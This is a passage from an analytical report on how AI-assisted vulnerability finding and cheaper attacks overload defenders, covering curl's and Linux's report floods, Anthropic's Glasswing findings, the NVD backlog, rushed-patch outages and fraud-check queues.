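Lohn's models say what a defender needs, but not whether growth on both sides favours one of them. The model of software flaws by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which the attacker gains first and the defender later, puts this into numbers. A program has *F* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*, both at random. The attacker is left with, on average,

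*A* × (*F* − *D*)/*F*

flaws that still work. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has nine to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, the number is back to nine.

In the model, the defender eventually wins because the number of flaws is limited and fixes are permanent. The model leaves out the new flaws that companies introduce whenever they install or change software, so a real defender has to find flaws faster than new ones appear. But if AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender benefits because it can fix them.

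In missile defence, by contrast, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect damage to grow in proportion to the attack even when the defender adds interceptors at the same rate. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying it, there is a 9% chance that both miss. Ten missiles then produce an average of 0.9 hits, and 100 missiles produce nine, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. A large enough number of interceptors would solve the problem in theory, but they would probably get in one another's way.

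Closing an exposed login page or replacing a reused password removes an opening until somebody makes the same mistake again. Reading alerts protects a company only against the current attack, and tomorrow's alerts will take just as much work. A company that expects many more routine attacks should therefore spend first on closing openings. The FortiGate campaign supports this, since a second login check would have blocked logins with stolen or guessed passwords without anyone having to read an alert.

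### Companies that nobody bothered to attack

Many organisations lack basic security measures. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and argues that they have got by largely because there were too few skilled attackers to reach them all. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which the FortiGate victims lacked, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

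Neglecting security can be a reasonable bet while attacks are expensive. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $3,000 of a skilled person's time and has a 2% chance of producing a $50,000 ransom. The average ransom income is $1,000 per attack, so the attacker loses $2,000 on average and the firm is safe even if its defences are terrible. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same attack makes an average profit of $900.

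Lohn's first formula shows how vulnerable a firm with few layers of defense is to more frequent attacks. If a firm has a single layer that fails 43% of the time and is attacked once every ten years on average, its chance of a breach in a given year is about 4%. If attacks become 100 times as common, so that ten arrive each year, a breach in any year is almost certain. For a firm with ten such layers, the same increase raises the yearly risk from 0.002% to 0.2%.

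Besides lacking money, defenders may not know about every system they need to fix. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and installed the fix on most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Two months later, attackers used that application to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had told the company to draw up an accurate list of its systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that an AI tool could have found the forgotten application, but attackers can use AI to look for it too, and they don't need the internal approval that Equifax's staff would.

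The paper discusses the objection that criminals deliberately hold back to avoid provoking governments, and gives reasons to doubt that this will last. Cheaper attacks bring in more attackers, who would find it hard to agree on a limit. Even careful criminals can misjudge the damage, as those who hacked the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 apparently did. AI may also hide the habits and reused tools that investigators rely on to identify an attacker.

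Smaller firms will get some protection without doing much. A cloud provider can install updates for all its customers at once, and safer software from large companies helps everyone who uses it. Relying on a shared supplier also carries a risk. In the ShinyHunters case, one supplier's failure exposed about 200 customers. The smallest firms are probably still better off on balance, because their own defences are unlikely to be better than a good supplier's.

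These firms could also face a shortage of outside help. Companies tend to spend heavily on security only after an attack succeeds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that if a wave of attacks hits many of them together, they will compete for the same few security specialists, and some will stay exposed for longer however much they are willing to pay. The limit would then be how many break-ins all the available specialists can clean up in a month. The paper recommends that companies prepare before the rush by listing their systems and measuring how long updates take to install. It also recommends that governments subsidise security audits for small firms and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, because much of the harm from a breach falls on customers rather than the company that could have prevented it.

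## Vulnerability reports to curl and other open-source projects

Many of the updates that companies are slow to install fix flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. The people who maintain it are often volunteers. They have to judge the security reports that strangers send them, and AI has made those reports much easier to produce. At curl, which publishes unusually detailed figures, the AI-written reports were mostly wrong at first. They then improved a great deal, which gave the maintainers even more work.

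curl is a program and code library that moves data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, typically works on it 50 hours a week, as he explains in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). No company owns the project, though some users pay for support.

### Invented flaws and the end of the bounty

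curl used to pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a real security flaw. In 2024, it confirmed about 15–16% of the reports it received. The number of reports more than doubled in 2025, but fewer than 5% were legitimate, according to an estimate by Stenberg in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

Many of the rest were "AI slop", nonsense that looked like expert work. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that attributed a vulnerability to a function curl doesn't contain and included a made-up crash record. Such reports were slow to dismiss because they sounded confident, so a maintainer had to look for the function and try to reproduce the crash.

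On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports and moved the reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, where its developers share their code. Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### Twice as many reports, and better ones

The invented flaws then almost disappeared, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving that spring at about double the 2025 rate, with the confirmed share back to 15–16%. Almost every reporter was using AI. It is unclear from curl's own figures whether the quality rose because people hoping for easy money had left or because the AI tools had improved.

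On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 vulnerability reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many had taken two months to arrive, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter, *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026). The maintainers hurried to assess the new reports because they didn't know when the next such day would come.

By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day on average, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. For the first time, his wife raised concerns about his working hours. In June he apologised to fellow developers because the reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes, as *Daniel's week* (5 June 2026) recounts.

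### Closed for July

From 1 July to 3 August, curl accepted no vulnerability reports, though customers with support contracts still got help. Stenberg also delayed the next release by two weeks to give the team time for any reports that had piled up (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026).

The pause broke a rule of the CVE program, which gives each publicly catalogued software vulnerability an identifier (a CVE). curl assigns these identifiers for its own flaws, and in return must respond to some critical ones within 72 hours. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that no such case came up. The maintainers rested and worked on improvements they had neglected.

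Stenberg knew of no attack that had exploited the pause, but could not rule one out. Attackers can use a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, so a month without known attacks is only weak evidence that the pause was safe. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. But some of them may not have known about the pause.

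### Ten reports a day in October

In early autumn, somebody reported a flaw that the curl team rated high severity, the project's first since October 2023. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the team brought the next release forward by a few weeks to fix it, along with 21 less serious flaws. Triage was still working, since the maintainers had recognised the most urgent report among many minor ones.

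About ten reports a day began to arrive a few days after that release. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October describes most of a week spent sorting, fixing and dismissing them. Under a new policy from 26 October, curl asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and to report only high and critical ones privately.

Software projects usually keep a flaw secret until they have released a fix, so that attackers can't use it first. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that curl's new policy of handling minor flaws publicly gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, and that each report still takes as much work. But more people can now share that work, and over 90% of past submissions were below high severity.

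The curl project could not ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one. But Stenberg planned to reject more reports of problems that would never hurt a user, such as those that require a bizarre combination of settings.

curl also cut the number of proposed code changes, called pull requests, that one contributor can have open at once to two. Like a limit on login prompts, this restricts how much of a maintainer's attention one sender can use up.

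### Forty-five findings in one email

On 5 November, Anthropic emailed curl a list of 45 security vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The findings came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service that uses AI to check important open-source projects. One of curl's maintainers had signed the project up for it.

curl confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, or 11%, all of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, classes another 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

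Whether this was a good result depends on what counts as a false positive. Only four of the 45 findings (9%) described no real problem, but 40 (89%) were not the security flaws promised in the email. Some were very unlikely to affect anyone.

curl had also begun to demand more before it called something a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% from spring. The higher threshold seems reasonable here, because the maintainers still looked at each finding and treated the lesser ones as bugs to fix. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of those bugs were still waiting.

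Anthropic sent another 25 findings, all rated low severity, in the first week of December. curl had a release due on 9 December, with 19 vulnerabilities to announce and 43 fixes to copy into older versions. Stenberg wrote in his 5 December newsletter that the team had postponed all 25 findings until after the release.

### Why better reports meant more work

A maintainer can reject a false report as soon as one essential claim fails. A real vulnerability takes much longer because somebody has to confirm it, judge its severity, write a fix, work out which versions contain the flaw, and publish an explanation for users. In his October slides, Stenberg put the time at "hours to days per issue", even though the fix is usually quick.

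A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a real vulnerability takes ten hours and every other report takes one. The monthly volumes below are approximations based on Stenberg's comparisons between years:

| Period | Reports a month | Real vulnerabilities | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 1.4 | 21 |
| 2025 | 20 | 1 | 29 |
| Spring 2026 | 40 | 6 | 94 |

The number of reports roughly doubled in each step. The work of handling them rose by less than 40% in the first step, because most of the new reports were junk, but more than tripled in the second. Even if each junk report takes three hours to dismiss, the work in the second step still rises by a factor of 2.4.

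The 2026 figure is probably too low because another 43% of that year's reports described ordinary bugs, and this calculation counts only one hour for each even though someone has to fix them.

The change also means that a team with 60 hours a month for security could handle only about 25 reports like those of spring 2026, compared with about 41 like those of 2025. So curl could handle fewer reports while arrivals doubled. However, the extra hours in 2026 mostly went into making curl safer, whereas in 2025 they mostly went into showing that reported flaws did not exist.

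AI-written reports are also far too long. Stenberg (2026) complains in *"ignore the slop"* that each one runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. But the reports often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce.

### A $315 scan and $128,000 of review

Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells tools for finding and blocking attacks on running software. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a simple AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings.

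Contrast assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs half an hour to judge each finding. Reviewing all the findings would then take 1,780 hours, nearly a year of full-time work, and cost about $128,000. That is around 400 times the cost of the scan, and it doesn't include the cost of fixing anything.

Contrast didn't do all this work, and it concedes that many of the findings weren't worth reviewing. It also benefits if customers distrust AI scanners. But picking out the worthwhile findings is difficult. Checking just the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high severity would still take 500 hours, and the two "critical" findings that Contrast describes in detail were both harmless.

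A more careful scan, with a separate AI agent for each type of flaw, would produce fewer false findings. Contrast estimated that this scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 to run, or $65,000 to $150,000 including review. The total is similar to that of a less careful scan, but most of the cost moves from review to scanning.

A company checking its own code pays for both the scan and the review, so it hardly matters how the cost is split between them. In open source, the reporter pays for the scan and the maintainers do the review. A reporter who chooses the cheap scan saves at least $42,000, by Contrast's figures, and leaves the maintainers with $128,000 of work instead of $22,000 to $43,000. Few reporters would send all 3,560 findings, but reporters have little reason to pay for the checking themselves.

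Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once. If each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours, 100 reports require five to 20 weeks of full-time work.

AI could also reduce the cost of review. Elastic, a software company, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. It built a system that examines a typical report for about $2, and says the system's conclusions match its engineers' 85% of the time. At that price, examining Contrast's 3,560 findings would cost about $7,000.

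But only 15% of reports to curl are valid, so a program that rejected every report there would also score 85%. Contrast had less success when it had three AI models vote on which findings to keep. Its engineers judged half of the remaining findings false. After sorting, maintainers also still have to fix and announce the real vulnerabilities, which accounts for much of the time those vulnerabilities take.

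### Linux, QEMU and Google

The security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had a similar experience to curl's. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said the team used to get two or three reports a week. AI slop raised that to about ten a week in 2025, and in 2026 the team was getting five to ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

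Several people using similar tools now often find the same bug, sometimes on the same day. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of this duplication, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that a fix already existed. Unlike copies of a spam message, two reports of one bug can look quite different, so someone has to understand both before discarding one.

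If many researchers can find a bug, attackers probably can too, so there is less reason to keep it secret. Tom's Hardware reports that the Linux kernel's documentation already included instructions in May to treat bugs found with AI as public. Linux 7.4 has a rewritten reporting guide with rules for first-time reporters and AI-found bugs, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that secrecy was only delaying the fixes.

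QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, is a clearer example of what goes unexamined. The number of reports it received began to rise around March 2026. One account filed 120 plausible issues within a few minutes. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long and would take about 17 minutes just to read, and Bennée still couldn't tell whether the problem was critical (*Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, 2026).

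Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern parts of the code without enough maintainers. These issues have been triaged, but Bennée thinks it unlikely that anyone will look at them further. The harm may be small, because the paid maintainers concentrate on the features that matter most for security, and many of the neglected parts are obscure.

Google's open-source bounty program stopped accepting most new reports on October 1, after a surge in automated submissions. The "vast majority" were invalid, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Google made an exception for flaws that could spread through the software supply chain, and plans to give an update in early 2027.

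Better AI tools were probably a major cause of the improvement in curl's reports, since Linux saw a similar improvement at about the same time. But Google was still offering rewards and getting mostly junk, which suggests that ending the rewards helped curl too. Google's case also shows that a rich company can run short of reviewers.

Maintainers face a similar load from code changes. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they receive are low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the figure was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main worry. The question combined low-quality code with AI-generated code, some of which may be good, so the results don't show how much of the work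 was wasted.

### Overload without an attack

The people sending these reports include security researchers, companies testing their AI tools, and people hoping for a reward or recognition. Most are not attackers, and many are trying to help. curl itself asked for the scan that produced 45 findings at once. Reports can therefore overload defenders even when no one is attacking.

The harm from neglected reports is hard to measure. Neglecting a report hurts users only if it describes a real flaw and an attacker finds that flaw before the project fixes it. Stenberg warned in April that criminals could use the same AI tools to find flaws first. None of these projects has described a break-in that resulted from a delayed report, so the evidence shows overworked maintainers and postponed work, but not yet the faster growth in harm expected from saturation.

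Attackers could still file dozens of convincing reports as decoys to delay the fix for a particular flaw. The 120 issues sent to QEMU show how quickly one account can file that many, though Bennée doesn't suggest that the sender was trying to delay a fix.

### More fixes and more contributors

The reports have exposed many real flaws. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-November, it had confirmed 81, according to a post by Stenberg. Nearly all of curl's recent vulnerabilities have been of low or medium severity. TechSpot reports that the Linux kernel went from about 500 CVEs per release to more than 1,500, most of them also minor.

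AI is also helping to fix bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in the latest Linux kernel release, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users.

At curl, the public list of minor flaws gave newcomers something to work on. By late November 2026, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and many of them had some help from AI. Five of the 14 people who had contributed at least ten changes that year were newcomers. The newcomers increase the team's capacity, but Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 21 November that he now spends more of his time reviewing other people's code.

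In the week before that newsletter, curl received eight new vulnerability reports, none of which proved real. Eight a week was a great relief after October, but it was still about four times the 2024 rate. It was also close to the seven received in one week in April, when reports were already arriving at twice the 2025 rate, according to *Daniel's week* (11 April 2026).

As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, the reports should decline only if people find flaws faster than developers add them. Even bug fixes can add flaws, and as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to look for gaps in it. In October, Stenberg expected the load to keep growing for now and probably slow down eventually.

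## The US vulnerability database and the pace of patching

After curl or another project announces a flaw, its users still have to learn that they are affected and install the fix. Many organisations rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry because its staff could not keep up. The number of catalogued flaws (CVEs) has grown enormously since then, while the number that attackers use has grown more slowly.

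### What happens after publication

A new CVE may contain little more than an identifier, a short description and some links. To make it easier to act on, NIST's analysts "enrich" it with a severity score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that could do. They also list the affected products, using a standard naming scheme called CPE.

A company's scanning software can compare those product names with the programs on its machines. If an entry has no product names, a scanner that relies on the NVD may miss the flaw on a machine that has it.

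The company then decides whether and when to install the fix. The severity score isn't enough to decide this, because a flaw scored 9.8 on a machine with no network connection may be less urgent than one scored 6.5 on a login page that criminals are already attacking. Staff may also have to test the fix and find a time to restart a system that people are using.

### How NIST fell behind

CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But about 48,000 new ones came out that year, and NIST already had a backlog from early 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, who told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

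AI probably did not cause the original overload, since the backlog began about two years before AI tools were finding serious flaws in large numbers. But by April 2026, Booth was attributing some of the growth in product names to tools based on language models.

Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to three groups of CVEs:

- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws confirmed in attacks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day
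- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it

All other new CVEs still go into the database, but with the lowest priority and no date for analysis. NIST also took CVEs it had not yet enriched off its schedule if they were published before 1 March. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one. An expert quoted in Security Magazine expects the changes to cause significant problems for tools hard-coded to rely on the NVD's scores.

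NIST acknowledges that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". Users can email to request an analysis, which NIST will schedule as resources allow, but someone must first notice that the flaw matters.

### From 48,000 CVEs to 100,000

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts exceeded a forecast of about 70,000 for the whole year that Infosecurity Magazine cited in April.

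Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching caused most of the increase. Much of it happened during the year, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At its record 2025 pace of about 3,500 a month, NIST could have enriched only a third of August's CVEs.

Microsoft used to publish about 100 vulnerability advisories a month, but it published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's threat research unit, Talos. A company's workload grows by less than the number of advisories, because one update often fixes many flaws. Windows users, for example, install each month's fixes as a package. But someone still has to work out whether any of those flaws is urgent enough to justify installing the package early.

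Attackers exploit few of these flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they had exploited three of the 975 flaws in September's release and one of the 1,415 in October's. Dontje expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of flaws in old code, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts.

### How many flaws attackers used

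Bressers put the number of exploited flaws at 1,363 by mid-November, or about 1.4% of the year's CVEs, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Google counted only 141 from January to August, up from 127 in all of 2025.

The two companies count different things. VulnCheck includes a flaw when it first finds evidence of exploitation, which can come long after the CVE's publication. Google's figure covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the eight months. This probably explains only part of a nearly tenfold gap, and Google may also require stronger evidence. But the two counts show similar growth once they are converted to monthly averages, using the 884 exploited flaws that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives for 2025:

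| Monthly average | 2025 | 2026 so far | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | 4,010 | 9,600 | 2.4 |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck | 74 | 130 | 1.8 |
| Exploited flaws, Google (to August) | 10.6 | 17.6 | 1.7 |

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck considers the share of CVEs that are exploited stable at about 1.4%. If the share is stable, twice as many CVEs means twice as many exploited flaws. But VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a share of 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026, so exploited flaws have grown more slowly than CVEs.

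Most of the growth seems to be recent. VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only slightly more than half of the 2025 total. The Next Web (2026) reasonably reported then that the feared wave of attacks had not happened. If Bressers counted in the same way, VulnCheck has added another 868 since June, or about 190 a month, more than twice the rate in the first half.

Google attributes the rise in its own count to the "rapid, targeted weaponization of high-risk exploits", not to a surge in zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which can reveal the flaw that the patch fixes and let them attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In February, CISA drew attention to a serious flaw that a security firm's AI agent had found in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four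 days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

This only partly fits the volume view. The attacks were routine because they used flaws that already had fixes, but their speed gave defenders less time. Supporting the saturation claim would require evidence that organisations patched serious flaws later because they had so many others to deal with, which the counts can't provide. The counts are also a poor measure of harm, because each flaw counts once whether it was used against one company or 10,000.

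Two counts of exploited flaws give a rough check on NIST's triage. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025. Even if all 324 are among the 1,363 flaws that VulnCheck knows attackers have used, at least three-quarters of those 1,363 did not get priority through CISA's list.

Some of those flaws would have qualified under NIST's other two criteria. But a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck found in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which people use to run websites. An obscure add-on for small shops' websites is unlikely to count as critical software or to be used by a federal agency. The shop owners who use it may be the people who most need a free database to learn about its flaws.

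### Project Glasswing's 217 fixes

AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists some of them in a public ledger.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Without the duplicates and the findings Anthropic had withdrawn, 5,276 remained:

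| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings they had received. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the total number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

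The ledger almost certainly understates what the project has achieved. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, found 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

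Anthropic added more than 60% of the listed findings during those last eight weeks, which probably left many maintainers little time to work on them. Some of the 1,654 duplicates that Garrity counts against the project may also be flaws that somebody else has already fixed, which is just as good for the software's users.

However, recent additions don't explain why there were only 15 new fixes. In early September, the ledger already contained nearly 2,300 findings that had not been fixed or withdrawn and were not duplicates. Even if all 15 fixes came from that group, maintainers fixed less than 1% of it in eight weeks. Unless the ledger is badly out of date, maintainers had almost stopped fixing findings.

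Anthropic also has a backlog. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years. Anthropic has therefore sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them in bulk. This moves some of the reviewing to maintainers, and volunteers like those at curl already have more reports than they can comfortably handle.

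AI could write more of the fixes, but it was unreliable in one test. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two models from earlier in 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, on fixing six serious and complicated flaws. Few attempts closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. These six flaws are not a fair sample of the thousands of minor ones, which may be much easier to fix.

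The unfixed findings have caused little visible harm. Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. But that figure excludes the findings that are still secret, which attackers with similar tools may also be able to find.

### How quickly organisations need to patch

The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, Poireault's magazine reported in October. If both figures are roughly right, attackers often exploit a flaw before organisations patch it.

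Faster patching would not stop every attack. About 23% of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were already under attack by the day their CVE came out, down from 29% in 2025. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, which means that exploitation begins, on average, a week before a patch exists.

A mean can be misleading here, because one flaw that attackers used secretly for months can shift it a lot. If attackers start using nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. A company that patched within a week would be in time for nine of the ten.

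The best policy for an overloaded company is therefore to install a few fixes very quickly and take more care over the rest. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of their publication, and Garrity found that this early exploitation had not grown as fast as the number of CVEs. But it is difficult to recognise those 200 among more than 30,000 others before the attacks begin, and harder without the details that NIST used to add.

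### Outages after hurried patching

Patching everything at once can itself cause outages. Suppose a company installs 100 updates a month and 0.5% of them break something important, causing one outage every two months. If the number of updates doubles, it has one outage a month. If its staff also cut testing to keep up, and the failure rate rises to 1%, it has two a month, four times the original rate.

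This may have begun to happen in November 2026, when a string of outages hit large organisations within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, give the following explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
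| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI. AI had recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and governments had urged everyone to update it. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, including the NSA's. The agency's explanation is compatible with Clayton's, since staff could have installed the patches during scheduled maintenance, but it does not mention PHP or any hurry.

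The other cases are weaker evidence. Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI, and did not explain what the network fix was for. It had been installing the fix since the summer, so the fix doesn't look like an emergency patch. The Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan did not mention patching in their explanations. Clayton told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

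The Straits Times reports that experts interviewed by Reuters still thought rapid patching was likely a major factor. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. A flood of CVEs could plausibly cause harm this way even if attackers never use most of them. But neither news story compares November with an ordinary month or gives the number of updates the organisations installed, so the outages could reflect more mistakes per update, more updates or an unlucky week.

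## Fraud checks on payments, benefits and enrolments

Fraud checks are harder to postpone than software patches. A bank has to accept or refuse a card payment within seconds, and a benefits office that takes too long leaves people without money for rent. When claims surged during the pandemic, US unemployment offices paid fraudsters an estimated $100 billion or more. British card issuers have done much better, stopping a growing share of attempted fraud even as attempts increased.

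### From a score to an investigator

A fraud check often starts with a model trained on past claims, some of which turned out to be false. The model scores each new claim using clues such as a bank account that also appears on 40 other claims. Claims that score below a threshold go through without review, and the rest go to investigators, though the office may refuse the highest-scoring claims automatically.

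Suppose an office gets 10,000 claims a day, of which 100 are false, and its investigators can review 200. A model flags the 200 most suspicious claims, which include 80 of the false ones. The office therefore catches 80% of the fraud and pays 20 false claims a day.

If the number of false claims rises to 1,000, the same staff can catch at most 20% of them, even if every claim they open is false. They will probably do slightly worse. If the model still flags 80% of false claims, along with the same 120 honest ones, 920 claims need review each day. Investigators who pick 200 of these at random catch about 174 false ones. The office then has to do something with the other 720:

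| Treatment of the 720 | False claims paid a day | Effect on honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Pay them | 826 | None |
| Hold them for review | 200 | About 94 more a day join a growing backlog |
| Hire enough staff to review them | 200 | A short delay |
| Refuse them | 200 | About 94 a day wrongly lose their money |

If the office pays claims that staff don't have time to check, ten times as many false claims lead to 41 times as many false payments. False claims make up most of this queue, unlike real attacks in a security operations centre's queue, so attackers can overload the staff without decoys.

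The flood of false claims also makes it more tempting to refuse flagged claims automatically, because 87% of them are now false, up from 40%. But honest people who appeal a refusal need someone to hear their case, and the investigators are already busy.

Scoring can also identify far more suspects than investigators have time to examine. According to a state report, California had not investigated 26,000 of the 28,000 highest-risk providers in Medi-Cal, its health insurance scheme for people on low incomes (Wiener, 2026, *California falls short on Medi-Cal fraud, state report says*). Health officials dispute the finding. A high risk score isn't proof of fraud, so the figure doesn't show how much money the state lost.

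### Unemployment insurance in the pandemic

In spring 2020, millions of Americans lost their jobs within a few weeks and applied for unemployment benefits. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, attributes the increased risk of fraud to this unprecedented demand and the need to respond quickly. The government also created four emergency schemes, which GAO says made existing problems worse. One covered self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their work. At first, it let applicants certify their own eligibility without documents.

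GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 likely totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11–15% of all benefits paid. GAO extrapolated statistically from a sample of payments. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Department of Labor replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" but did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic.

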